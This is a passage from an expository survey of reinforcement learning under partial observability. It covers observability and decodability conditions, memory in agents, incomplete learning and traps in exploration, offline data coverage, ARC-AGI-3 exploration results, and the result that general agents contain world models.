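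### How much an observation has to reveal

Between a perfect lamp and no lamp there are lamps that are right only some of the time. To measure how useful they are, put the observation probabilities in a matrix, with a column for each state and a row for each observation. For a sensor that reports one of two states and is right with probability q, the matrix is

| | True state 1 | True state 2 |
|---|---|---|
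| Sensor reports 1 | q | 1 − q |
| Sensor reports 2 | 1 − q | q |

Multiplying this matrix by a belief gives the probabilities of the possible observations. If two different beliefs give the same probabilities, no number of readings of that kind can distinguish them. The smallest singular value measures how close the matrix comes to giving different beliefs the same probabilities. It is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale the length of a vector, including the difference between two beliefs. For the two-state sensor, the matrix scales the difference (1, −1) by 2q − 1, so the smallest singular value is 2q − 1 when q is at least 0.5.

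The table also shows how many readings are enough to identify a state that doesn't change, with 95% confidence, by going with the majority.

| Sensor is right | Smallest singular value | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 7 |
| 51% | 0.02 | about 6,800 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

A lamp on the lock that is right only 80% of the time still removes nearly all of the difficulty. The agent can test each digit 25 times in each position and keep the one for which the lamp usually indicates success. This takes 1,500 attempts for all six positions and finds the whole code with a probability of over 97%.

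With a lamp that is right 51% of the time, the same method would need about 1.7 million attempts to reach the same confidence. The agent would need fewer attempts if it ignored the lamp and tried all million codes.

Jin and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee for learning. It applies if there are at least as many possible observations as states and the smallest singular value of every observation matrix is at least some positive number α. The number of attempts their algorithm needs then grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions, observations and steps, and with 1/α. If either assumption is dropped, some problems require exponentially many attempts from any learner.

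*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar guarantee for a simpler algorithm. The agent considers every model that fits its experience almost as well as the best one. It chooses the one that predicts the highest reward, follows that model's best policy for one attempt, and adds the result to its data. If the predicted reward doesn't arrive, the data will eventually rule the model out. On the dark lock, each failure rules out only one code, so the algorithm would take up to a million attempts.

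They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of attempts must grow at least in proportion to 1/α, until trying every sequence takes fewer attempts. With the 51% lamp, an agent that tests digits one at a time already needs more attempts than one that tries every sequence.

### Learning from several observations in a row

A single observation often can't distinguish the states, but a short sequence may. Kaelbling and colleagues' example has four squares in a row. The goal is on square 3, and the other three squares look identical. The observation matrix therefore has three identical columns, so its smallest singular value is zero. But those three squares differ in what the agent is likely to see after a move.

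| Agent starts on | Chance of seeing the goal after EAST | Chance of seeing the goal after WEST |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Square 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

EAST alone gives a different result for each square, but it can't distinguish every mixture of squares. An agent that is certainly on square 4 has a 0.1 chance of seeing the goal after EAST, and so does an agent with an 8/9 chance of being on square 1 and a 1/9 chance of being on square 2. Results from WEST separate these cases. The condition therefore has to cover mixtures of states as well as individual ones. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi prove that planning can remain intractable when every pair of states produces clearly different observations but some mixtures don't.

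There is an exception when each action always has the same result in the same state. For this case, Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only a modest number of attempts and modest computing, provided any two states produce different observations. The lock with the unreliable lamp meets this condition.

Liu and colleagues extend their guarantee to cases where m observations in a row, with the actions between them, reveal enough about the state. The guarantee then covers problems with more states than distinct observations. The number of attempts needed grows with Aᵐ, because the agent may have to try many short action sequences to find one that reveals the state. They prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. With ten actions, if only one particular sequence of five reveals the state, the agent needs on the order of 100,000 attempts to find it.

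### The cost of computing the answer

An algorithm that needs few attempts may still need far too much computation. Liu and colleagues' algorithm has to solve a planning problem over all the remaining models to choose the most promising one, and the obvious way to do this takes exponential time.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi found a condition that makes planning easier. Write O for the observation matrix and b and b′ for any two beliefs. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step,

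‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of the differences. A sensor that is right 80% of the time about two states has γ = 0.6. With many states, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 0.5. The condition places no restriction on how the environment moves from state to state, which is useful because an engineer can often improve a robot's sensors but can't change the physics of its surroundings.

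The condition works because it makes the distant past matter less. Suppose two agents start with different beliefs and then receive the same observations. If one starts with the correct belief and the other gives every state equal probability, the expected difference between their beliefs after t steps is at most

(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × S

where S is the number of states. For the two-state sensor with γ = 0.6, this falls below 0.01 after 39 steps. The agent can therefore plan as if only its recent history existed, which leaves far fewer histories to consider.

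The planning time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows as the problem size raised to a power that slowly increases with the size. For a problem of size 1,000, n³ is a billion, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹, and a typical quasi-polynomial, n raised to the power log₂ n, is about 10³⁰. That is far less than exponential time but still too long for practical use. The power also grows as 1/γ⁴, which is about 8 for γ = 0.6 and over 6 million for γ = 0.02. The paper proves that no polynomial-time method exists under this condition if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture, is true.

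A second paper by Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), extends the result to an agent that doesn't know the model. Because the agent can't see states, it can't directly check that it has explored all of them. Seeing every possible observation isn't enough, because one state may produce all of them. The algorithm looks for a small set of policies whose observation probabilities can be combined to reproduce those of any other policy. By following these policies, the agent explores every hidden state it can reach with reasonable probability, without knowing which ones it has visited. The number of attempts and the computing time are both quasi-polynomial.

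### Guessing the state now and then

A newer condition drops the requirement that the agent forget its past. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) defines a POMDP as ρ-decodable if each step has a decoder that guesses the state from one observation and is correct with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is.

If each camera image could come from at most four places, for example, a decoder that picks one at random is right at least a quarter of the time. The chance that it is never right in 25 observations is less than one in a thousand. If the agent knew when the decoder was last right, it could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each recent step that the decoder was last right then. Together with the recent history, these probabilities approximate the belief state well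 enough to plan in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ρ.

The belief may still depend on events long ago. Dobson and colleagues construct a POMDP in which observations are reasonably informative, but the effect of the starting belief takes many steps to fade, in proportion to the number of states. In such a world, an agent could do poorly if it remembers only a window of recent observations, but well if it keeps updating a compact summary.

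Decodability is also easier to check than observability. A computer can find the largest possible ρ in polynomial time, but finding the largest γ is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. Every γ-observable POMDP is also decodable, with ρ at least a constant times γ².

However, the result is about planning. On the dark lock, the agent is either on the correct path or off it, so a decoder that guesses at random is right half the time and ρ is 0.5. This correctly classifies the lock as easy to plan when the code is known, but a learner still needs up to a million attempts to find the code, because a guess that is right by chance gives the agent no information.

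None of these conditions holds for the inspection robot if the state includes every lamp. Its camera can produce at most 2,000 observations, while the building has about 10³⁰⁴ states, and more steps won't reveal the state of a sealed lamp. But if the robot only has to report on rooms it can enter, it can walk to the room and look. The conditions are therefore sufficient for efficient planning or learning, but not necessary. A task's difficulty depends on how much of the hidden state it requires knowing, which is usually much less than all of it.

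### How much memory is enough?

Most working agents use a neural network to choose actions from part of the history, rather than computing exact belief states. The simplest design uses only the latest observation, so it can't tell apart places that look alike. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi note that the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory, and that even finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard.

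How much an agent gains from memory varies from task to task. Take the flickering lamp whose hidden relay keeps its position from one minute to the next with probability 0.9. After each reading, which matches the relay 80% of the time, the agent has to say whether the relay is up. Now compare this with a corridor of 50 identical squares. A sign at the entrance shows whether to turn left or right at the far end, and the agent can't go back to look at it again. These are the best possible scores with different amounts of memory:

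| What the agent can use | Relay position correct | Correct turn at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 80% | 50% |
| Last two | 80% | 50% |
| Last three | 82.3% | 50% |
| Last four | 82.8% | 50% |
| Whole history | about 83% | 100% |

A second reading of the lamp doesn't help, because when two readings disagree, the newer one is the better guide. With three readings, two earlier ones that agree can outweigh the latest. Using more than four adds almost nothing, since the relay has probably moved since the older readings.

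In the corridor, an agent that remembers only its last four observations does no better than a coin toss. The theorem about forgetting doesn't apply, because the sign's message stays relevant and nothing the agent sees inside the corridor reveals which way to turn. Yet the agent needs to remember only one bit. A designer who measured memory by the number of stored observations would conclude that the corridor requires over ten times as much memory as the relay, when the agent only needs to choose better which information to keep.

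Memory can help even when the agent sees the whole state. Zhu points out that an agent in an unfamiliar environment can use past transitions to learn how that environment behaves. A robot that can see its exact position may still need to remember that its wheels slipped on the last three corners.

### Stacks, recurrent networks and attention

Designers have three common ways to give a network a memory. The first is to stack recent observations into a single input. The Atari-playing agents that DeepMind introduced in 2013 used the last four frames, because a single frame of *Pong* shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Stacking is simple, but the designer has to choose how many observations to include, and the agent loses everything older.

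A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation, much as an agent updates a belief state. In principle, this state can hold the sign's message through a corridor of any length, but training the network to do this is difficult. Feedback on whether it turned the right way comes only at the end, and the training method has to trace that feedback through every update to the step where the sign appeared. Over many steps, the training signal tends to fade to nothing or become unstable.

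Attention, the mechanism in today's large language models, keeps a record of earlier inputs and calculates how much weight to give each one at every decision. The agent can therefore use the sign directly, however many squares ago it appeared, if it is still in the record. But the record grows with the history, so the agent needs more storage and computing at each step and eventually has to discard or summarise something.

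In 2015, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone compared stacking frames with recurrence, using Atari games in which the screen went blank at random on half of the steps. Their recurrent network received one frame at a time and learned to play about as well overall as a network given a stack of frames covering the same length of history. But when both learned on normal screens and were then tested on flickering ones, the recurrent network's performance fell less.

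In 2023, Tianwei Ni and colleagues compared recurrent networks with transformers, which use attention, on corridor tasks much like the one above. The transformers could use information from 1,500 steps earlier. This supports using attention to remember things for a long time, though remembering a sign in an otherwise empty corridor is easier than choosing what to remember in a busy building.

### Missing information or poor use of it?

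A low score can mean that the agent never received the information it needed, or that it received it and failed to use it. Comparing the agent with an ideal reasoner that has the whole history separates the two. In the relay, an agent that follows the latest reading is wrong 20% of the time, and the ideal reasoner is still wrong about 17% of the time. Better memory would therefore remove only about three of those 20 percentage points, and removing the rest would require a better sensor. In the corridor, an agent with a short window is wrong half the time, entirely because it discarded information it had received.

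This calculation requires an exact model, which engineers rarely have. They can instead add a fact to the agent's input and check whether its performance improves. If a fact that its sensors never delivered helps, the agent was missing information. If repeating a fact already in its history helps, the agent had the information but was using it badly.

Nelson Liu and colleagues ran a test of the second kind on language models in 2023. They gave each model a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models usually did best when it was near the beginning or the end. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the answer was in the middle than when it had no documents at all. Moving the document didn't change the information available, so the differences between positions came from how the models used it. The result shows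 that giving an agent its whole history doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Those models are several generations old, though, so the result doesn't show how often current ones fail in this way.

An agent can also miss information because of something it did much earlier. In another of Ni and colleagues' corridors, the agent had to step away from the corridor at the start to read the sign, but reading it helped only at the far end. The agent had to learn that reading the sign was worthwhile, and the transformers' longer memory gave them no advantage in learning this.

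## What does an agent's own behaviour keep it from seeing?

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so it can miss information that its sensors could have picked up, such as the message on a sign it walks past. An agent that makes an early mistake about part of the world may avoid that part and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### Giving up on the better option

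Suppose the inspection robot has two ways to restart a lamp that has tripped. It can reset the breaker, which it knows works half the time, or send a radio signal, which works 60% of the time. The robot doesn't know the second figure, and it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate for the signal as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of that rate is

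(s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

The robot's estimate for the signal stays at or above 0.5 until failures outnumber successes. If the robot always uses the method that looks better, and chooses the signal when they tie, it will start with the signal and drop it as soon as failures are one ahead. From then on it uses only the breaker and gets no more evidence about the signal, so its low estimate never changes.

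Let x be the chance that failures ever get one ahead. The first attempt fails with probability 0.4, which is enough. If it succeeds, failures have to gain one to draw level and another to get ahead, and each gain has probability x. So

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is correct when success is more likely than failure. It matches the standard formula for this kind of random walk, which gives 0.4 ÷ 0.6. Two robots in three will therefore settle permanently on the worse method despite applying Bayes' rule correctly, and almost half of all robots will do so within three attempts.

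The risk is lower if the robot has to try the signal a fixed number of times before it compares the methods. With 20 required attempts, the chance that it wrongly drops the signal at some point falls to 29%, and with 100, to about 3.5%. But if the signal worked only 40% of the time, 100 attempts with it would restart ten fewer lamps on average than 100 attempts with the breaker.

A robot that planned ahead would value an attempt partly for what it might learn, but it would still sometimes give up too early. If each later attempt counts 10% less than the one before, the best policy drops the signal when the first two attempts fail, which has a 16% chance. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a seller who doesn't know how customers will respond to different prices may never learn which price is best, even when following the best possible policy. Economists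 call this incomplete learning. David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer extended the finding in 1988 to agents with much wider choices.

### A belief that the agent never tests

Unlike the robot, which tried the radio signal, the ideal agent described by Leike and Hutter (2015) in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* never tries anything new. This agent, AIXI, gives possible environments starting weights that depend on the choice of programming language, as in Solomonoff's method. A poor choice of language adds only a limited number of errors in pure prediction, but Leike and Hutter show that there is no such guarantee for an agent that chooses its own actions.

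Leike and Hutter's construction starts from any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "stay in room 1". Let ξ be AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent keeps to the policy, but after any departure gives zero reward forever, which they call hell. Their "dogmatic prior" weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, the agent starts out 99% sure that leaving room 1 leads to hell.

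Leaving is worth at most a 1% chance of perfect reward, or about 0.0099, so the agent stays as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from staying. While it stays, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. Unlike the robot, which could never find out about the sealed lamp, this agent could settle its question by opening a door, but it judges the risk too great.

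A dogmatic prior can make an agent do worse than chance. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right. It will average 1/3 per bit forever, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of language gives that policy a nearly maximal score on a well-known formal measure of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to cases where AIXI's mixture is not one of the environments the agent considers.

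There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward still succeeds at prediction, because the risk of hell later doesn't affect its choices. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in fully visible environments where they can always return to any state, provided they look further ahead as time passes.

Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind such a prior are unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose it, but they have no rule that excludes these languages. Requiring a short translator to and from a standard language doesn't work well. When ε is 0.01, translating in one direction takes only seven bits. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the policy, and "stay in room 1" is a short description. The rule also wouldn't specify which language should be the standard.

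Agents with less extreme priors also stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of an agent with two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with a 50% belief that it will never give a reward. Each later reward counts 10% less than the one before. At the start, trying the second button has a higher expected value (0.5875) than pressing the first (0.5). But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the button will never give a reward rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never presses that button again and won't find out if it starts giving rewards at step 101.

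### When exploring can ruin the agent

One remedy is to make the agent keep exploring, for example by choosing a random action one time in a hundred. This works if the agent can recover from every mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that it can, by requiring an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

The assumption fails if the environment contains a trap, a situation that an agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers what it can achieve. A stairwell is a trap for the inspection robot, which can fall down the stairs but can't climb them.

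Cohen and colleagues prove that traps pose a problem for any agent with a very broad guarantee of success. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This requirement is weak in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it by doing the best it can from there. The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action whose expected reward approaches the maximum in the long run.

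The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying every plan that a computer could carry out. Suppose it descended the stairs ten times and then never again, although it kept passing them. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which an eleventh descent brings maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent would keep missing the best available option, which contradicts its guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of descents, and to any other computable plan.

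If each descent has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 459 of them is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving an endless series is zero. The robot can avoid destruction only if it eventually loses the opportunity to descend. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that the agent will be either destroyed or "incapacitated", by which they mean that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose gap shrinks to zero only on average.

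"Incapacitated" covers some harmless outcomes. If the owner locks the stairwell, the robot loses one way to destroy itself and very little else. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, but argue that a capable agent in the real world could become unable to destroy itself only by losing much of its power to act. The theorem also sets no time limit, so a robot with a ten-year working life might be scrapped before it fell.

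The result is a strong reason not to demand optimality in every computable environment. AIXI lacks this guarantee because it may stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable in a dangerous world. They mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tested it, although he realised he might be missing something wonderful.

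### Exploring with a mentor

An agent that can't safely try everything needs another way to decide what to try. Researchers have proposed that it take only actions it can probably undo, plan for the worst case that fits its evidence, or practise in a simulator first. It could also ask for help when the situation is unlike any it knows.

Cohen and colleagues develop the last idea into an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, it calculates how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor if the mentor takes over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it does what it currently believes is best.

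The probability that Mentee hands over control provably falls to zero, and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that Mentee's starting beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, that those beliefs leave it only a finite amount to learn, and that it looks only a limited distance ahead. If Mentee kept handing over control with more than some fixed probability, it would keep learning by at least a fixed amount and would eventually exceed that finite total, which is impossible.

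The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and an agent that fell into one lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee scored better than its mentor and better than three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

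Mentee's guarantee is much weaker than optimality, because it may never learn about anything the mentor avoids. If the caretaker never uses the radio signal, Mentee might not discover that the signal works better than the breaker. Mentee can still enter a trap while doing what it estimates is best, if it has generalised badly from what the mentor showed it. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child's mistakes lead to broken arms rather than broken necks.

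### Learning from a fixed record

An agent can completely avoid the dangers of exploring by learning from a record of what others did. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning, and its intended uses include medicine and driving. The agent's data are then limited by the choices of whoever made the record rather than by its own.

The concentrability coefficient, C, is the usual measure of how well a record covers the possibilities. For each pair of a state and an action, we take the highest probability with which any policy could be in that state and take that action at some step. We then divide this by the pair's share of the record. C is the largest of these ratios.

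Suppose the caretaker comes to a junction each day, turns left or right, and inspects the wing at the end. The table shows the coverage in two records of these trips.

| State and action | Share when 90% of trips go left | Share when half go left |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn left | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Junction, turn right | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Left wing, inspect | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Right wing, inspect | 0.05 | 0.25 |
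| C | 20 | 4 |

A policy of always turning right takes that action at the junction with probability 1, compared with 0.05 in the record, so the action is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times as frequent under that policy. The best possible value of C here is 4, because there are four pairs and some policy reaches each of them with certainty. If the caretaker never turned right, C would be infinite.

A low C does not guarantee that the agent can learn a good policy from a reasonable number of entries, even when combined with realizability. Researchers usually require this second condition too, which means that the agent's list of candidate value functions includes the correct one. Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured in 2019 that the two conditions are not enough, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), even for agents that see the full state.

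Simplified slightly, their example gives the agent one decision. It can take a sure payment of 3/8, or go through a door to a room picked at random from a hidden subset of many rooms. The rooms in the subset lead either to a prize of 1 or to nothing. The other rooms, which the agent can never reach, lead either to a different exit or to nothing. There are two possible worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
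|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms behind the door | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that such a room leads to the prize | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that any other room leads to the different exit | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Prizes per entry, over all rooms | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Different exits per entry, over all rooms | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better choice | the payment | the door |

The record covers all the rooms evenly, including the unreachable ones, so its totals are the same in both worlds. Only a room that appears more than once can help the agent tell the worlds apart. With a million rooms and 100 entries about them, the chance that any room repeats is about 0.5%. Yet C is at most 16, and the agent has only two value functions to choose between.

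Foster and colleagues prove that the number of entries an agent needs can grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. For a problem of this kind with as many states as the robot's building, that is around 10¹⁰¹ entries. They call the cause over-coverage, meaning that the record includes rooms the agent can never reach. The agent would have no trouble if the record left those rooms out.

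They also prove a version for records that come from real policies, in which the misleading states are merely rare. But they note that learning can succeed under stronger conditions. For instance, it is enough that each action always has the same result in the same state, or that a standard learning method's update to any candidate function always produces another candidate function.

Researchers later asked whether it helps to record whole trips instead of separate steps. It would in the example, because every trip begins at the door and so visits only reachable rooms. In 2024, Volodymyr Tkachuk, Gellért Weisz and Csaba Szepesvári proved that whole trips are enough in general if C is low and the value of every policy is a weighted sum of known features. The same year, Zeyu Jia and colleagues proved that whole trips don't remove the difficulty of evaluating a given policy when the agent knows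 only that the policy's value function is among its candidates. So a record's usefulness depends on how much it covers, how it was made and what the agent already knows.

### How well do current systems explore?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, released one in March 2026 that requires exploration. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the test, describes a set of simple video games on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. The AI system gets a few keys, and in some games it can also click on squares. It is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to discover what the keys do, which objects it controls and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made later levels combine what the system had to learn in earlier ones.

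Each level's score compares the system's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

score = (h ÷ a)²

The scoring makes a small allowance for beating the baseline, which is roughly the median action count among people who completed the level the first time they played the game. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% on that level. ARC Prize stops it at five times the baseline, where it would get 4%. Exploratory actions count in full, but thinking does not count, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. The score therefore rewards a system that learns a lot from each action. Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a system that matched the baseline on the first and failed the rest would score 6.7%.

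ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

These are some of the results on games that ARC Prize keeps private:

| Model | Result reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
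|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March 2026 | 0.50% | none |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | by July 2026 | 0.43% | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 7.8% | none |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

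Early scores show how poorly leading models explored in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, lower than its predecessor's. Part of the problem was memory. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

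Astra's results support this explanation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the Standard harness. The adapter is a general memory system with no hints about the games. Harnesses that researchers had built around particular games transferred less well. With one, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

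ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. Astra, at its highest effort setting on the Provider Adapter, instead used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It wrote its own shorthand for the positions of objects and the effects of each control. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to check its predictions against what it saw.

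These results are strong evidence that an AI system can now explore a small, unfamiliar world efficiently. They don't rule out that practice on similar games helped, a risk the ARC-AGI-3 paper raises. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. The games also contain no lasting traps, since a bad move can at worst waste actions or lose a game.

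## What must a general agent have learned about its world?

A system that wins an unfamiliar game in few moves must have learned something about what its controls do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent, one that does well at many kinds of task, must learn a model of its world. The paper shows how someone could work out the approximate probability of every outcome of every action just by setting the agent goals and watching what it chose. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can keep checking the world itself.

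The theorem does not imply that the argument from bounded observation is wrong or that general agents are impossible, for reasons that lie in its details. It seems to clash with the argument because it appears to require a general agent to know how its whole world works, while no agent observes more than a small part of its world.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem covers a simple kind of world, with finitely many states and probabilities that don't change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

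A basic goal consists of a set of acceptable states or actions and a time (now, the next step, or eventually). Basic goals can form a sequence that the agent has to complete in order, and a larger goal can offer several sequences as alternatives. The depth n of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, through a series of steps that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to weigh the chance that the repair will fail against the chance that it won't find an engineer.

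The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy achieves it)

If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The definition applies regardless of how the agent works, how it was trained or whether its preferences are consistent.

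Let p be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to a particular next state, and let p̂ be the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The agent's policy therefore contains a world model, and the model must become more accurate as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often.

### How choices reveal probabilities

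Suppose a stiff door leads from room 12 to room 13. When the inspection robot pushes it, the robot gets through with probability p and otherwise stays in room 12. We don't know p, but we can give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- flash its light, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times
- sound its horn, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times

The robot can take as long as it likes to return to room 12 after getting through, so its chance of success depends only on p and on which alternative it picks. Its first action commits it to one of them. If p is 0.3, these are the best achievable chances:

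| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | horn |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | horn |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | horn |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | light |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | light |

As we raise k from 0, an ideal robot switches from the horn to the light at k = 3. The switch comes at the median number of successes, which is always close to 10p, so we estimate p as 3 ÷ 10. We don't need to watch the robot push the door, because its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.

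A less competent robot gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may pick the worse alternative whenever that is at least half as likely as the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving estimates from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes make the estimate more precise, because the likely range of successes grows only with the square root of the number of pushes.

Each push adds two basic goals to the sequence (pushing the door in room 12, then ending up in the required place), and the opening signal adds one, so a depth of 101 allows 50 pushes. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at that depth, the error is at most about 0.075 if p is 0.5, and at most about 0.015 if p is 0.01.

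The second figure is larger than the probability itself. If a door opens 1% of the time, the chance that 50 pushes all fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Even an ideal robot would then bet on never getting through, as it would if the door were welded shut. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited depth or a failure rate above zero may not have learned some rare transitions. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the true probability in this example, the agent would need to handle goals with a depth of about 22,000.

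But the bound reflects only what can be inferred from this family of goals, while the definition requires competence on every goal up to the given depth. Suppose a second door opens half the time, and the robot must get through either the stiff door on one push (a 1 in 100 chance) or the second door on seven pushes in a row (1 in 128). A robot that thought the stiff door never opened would pick the second door and succeed only 78% as often as the best policy, so its failure rate would exceed 0.1. An agent competent on all goals may therefore have to know more about rare events than the bound implies.

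The theorem also applies to agents that usually fail. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 that handles goals up to depth 901 has the same error bound as one with a failure rate of 0.1 that handles goals up to depth 101.

### What it means to contain a model

The theorem shows that the agent's policy determines the probabilities, but not that the agent stores them as a list or uses them to plan. Similarly, someone could recover the multiplication table by questioning a person, whether that person had memorised it or worked out each answer.

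This is still stronger than an older result often cited for the same purpose. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule. That rule could be to do the same thing in every state, which nobody could use to predict anything.

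The questions about the door measure what the agent treats as likely when it chooses. If an agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is true. If the agent is also competent in the world, the recovered model is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

An agent can also be fully competent without understanding every cause. Suppose pressing a button changes a relay and a lamp in the same step. To pursue goals in this building, the robot needs the probability of each combination of relay and lamp states, but it doesn't need to know whether the relay drives the lamp or the lamp drives the relay. If an electrician disconnected one of them, the robot would need to know which drives the other. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned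 a causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

### Recovering a model in practice

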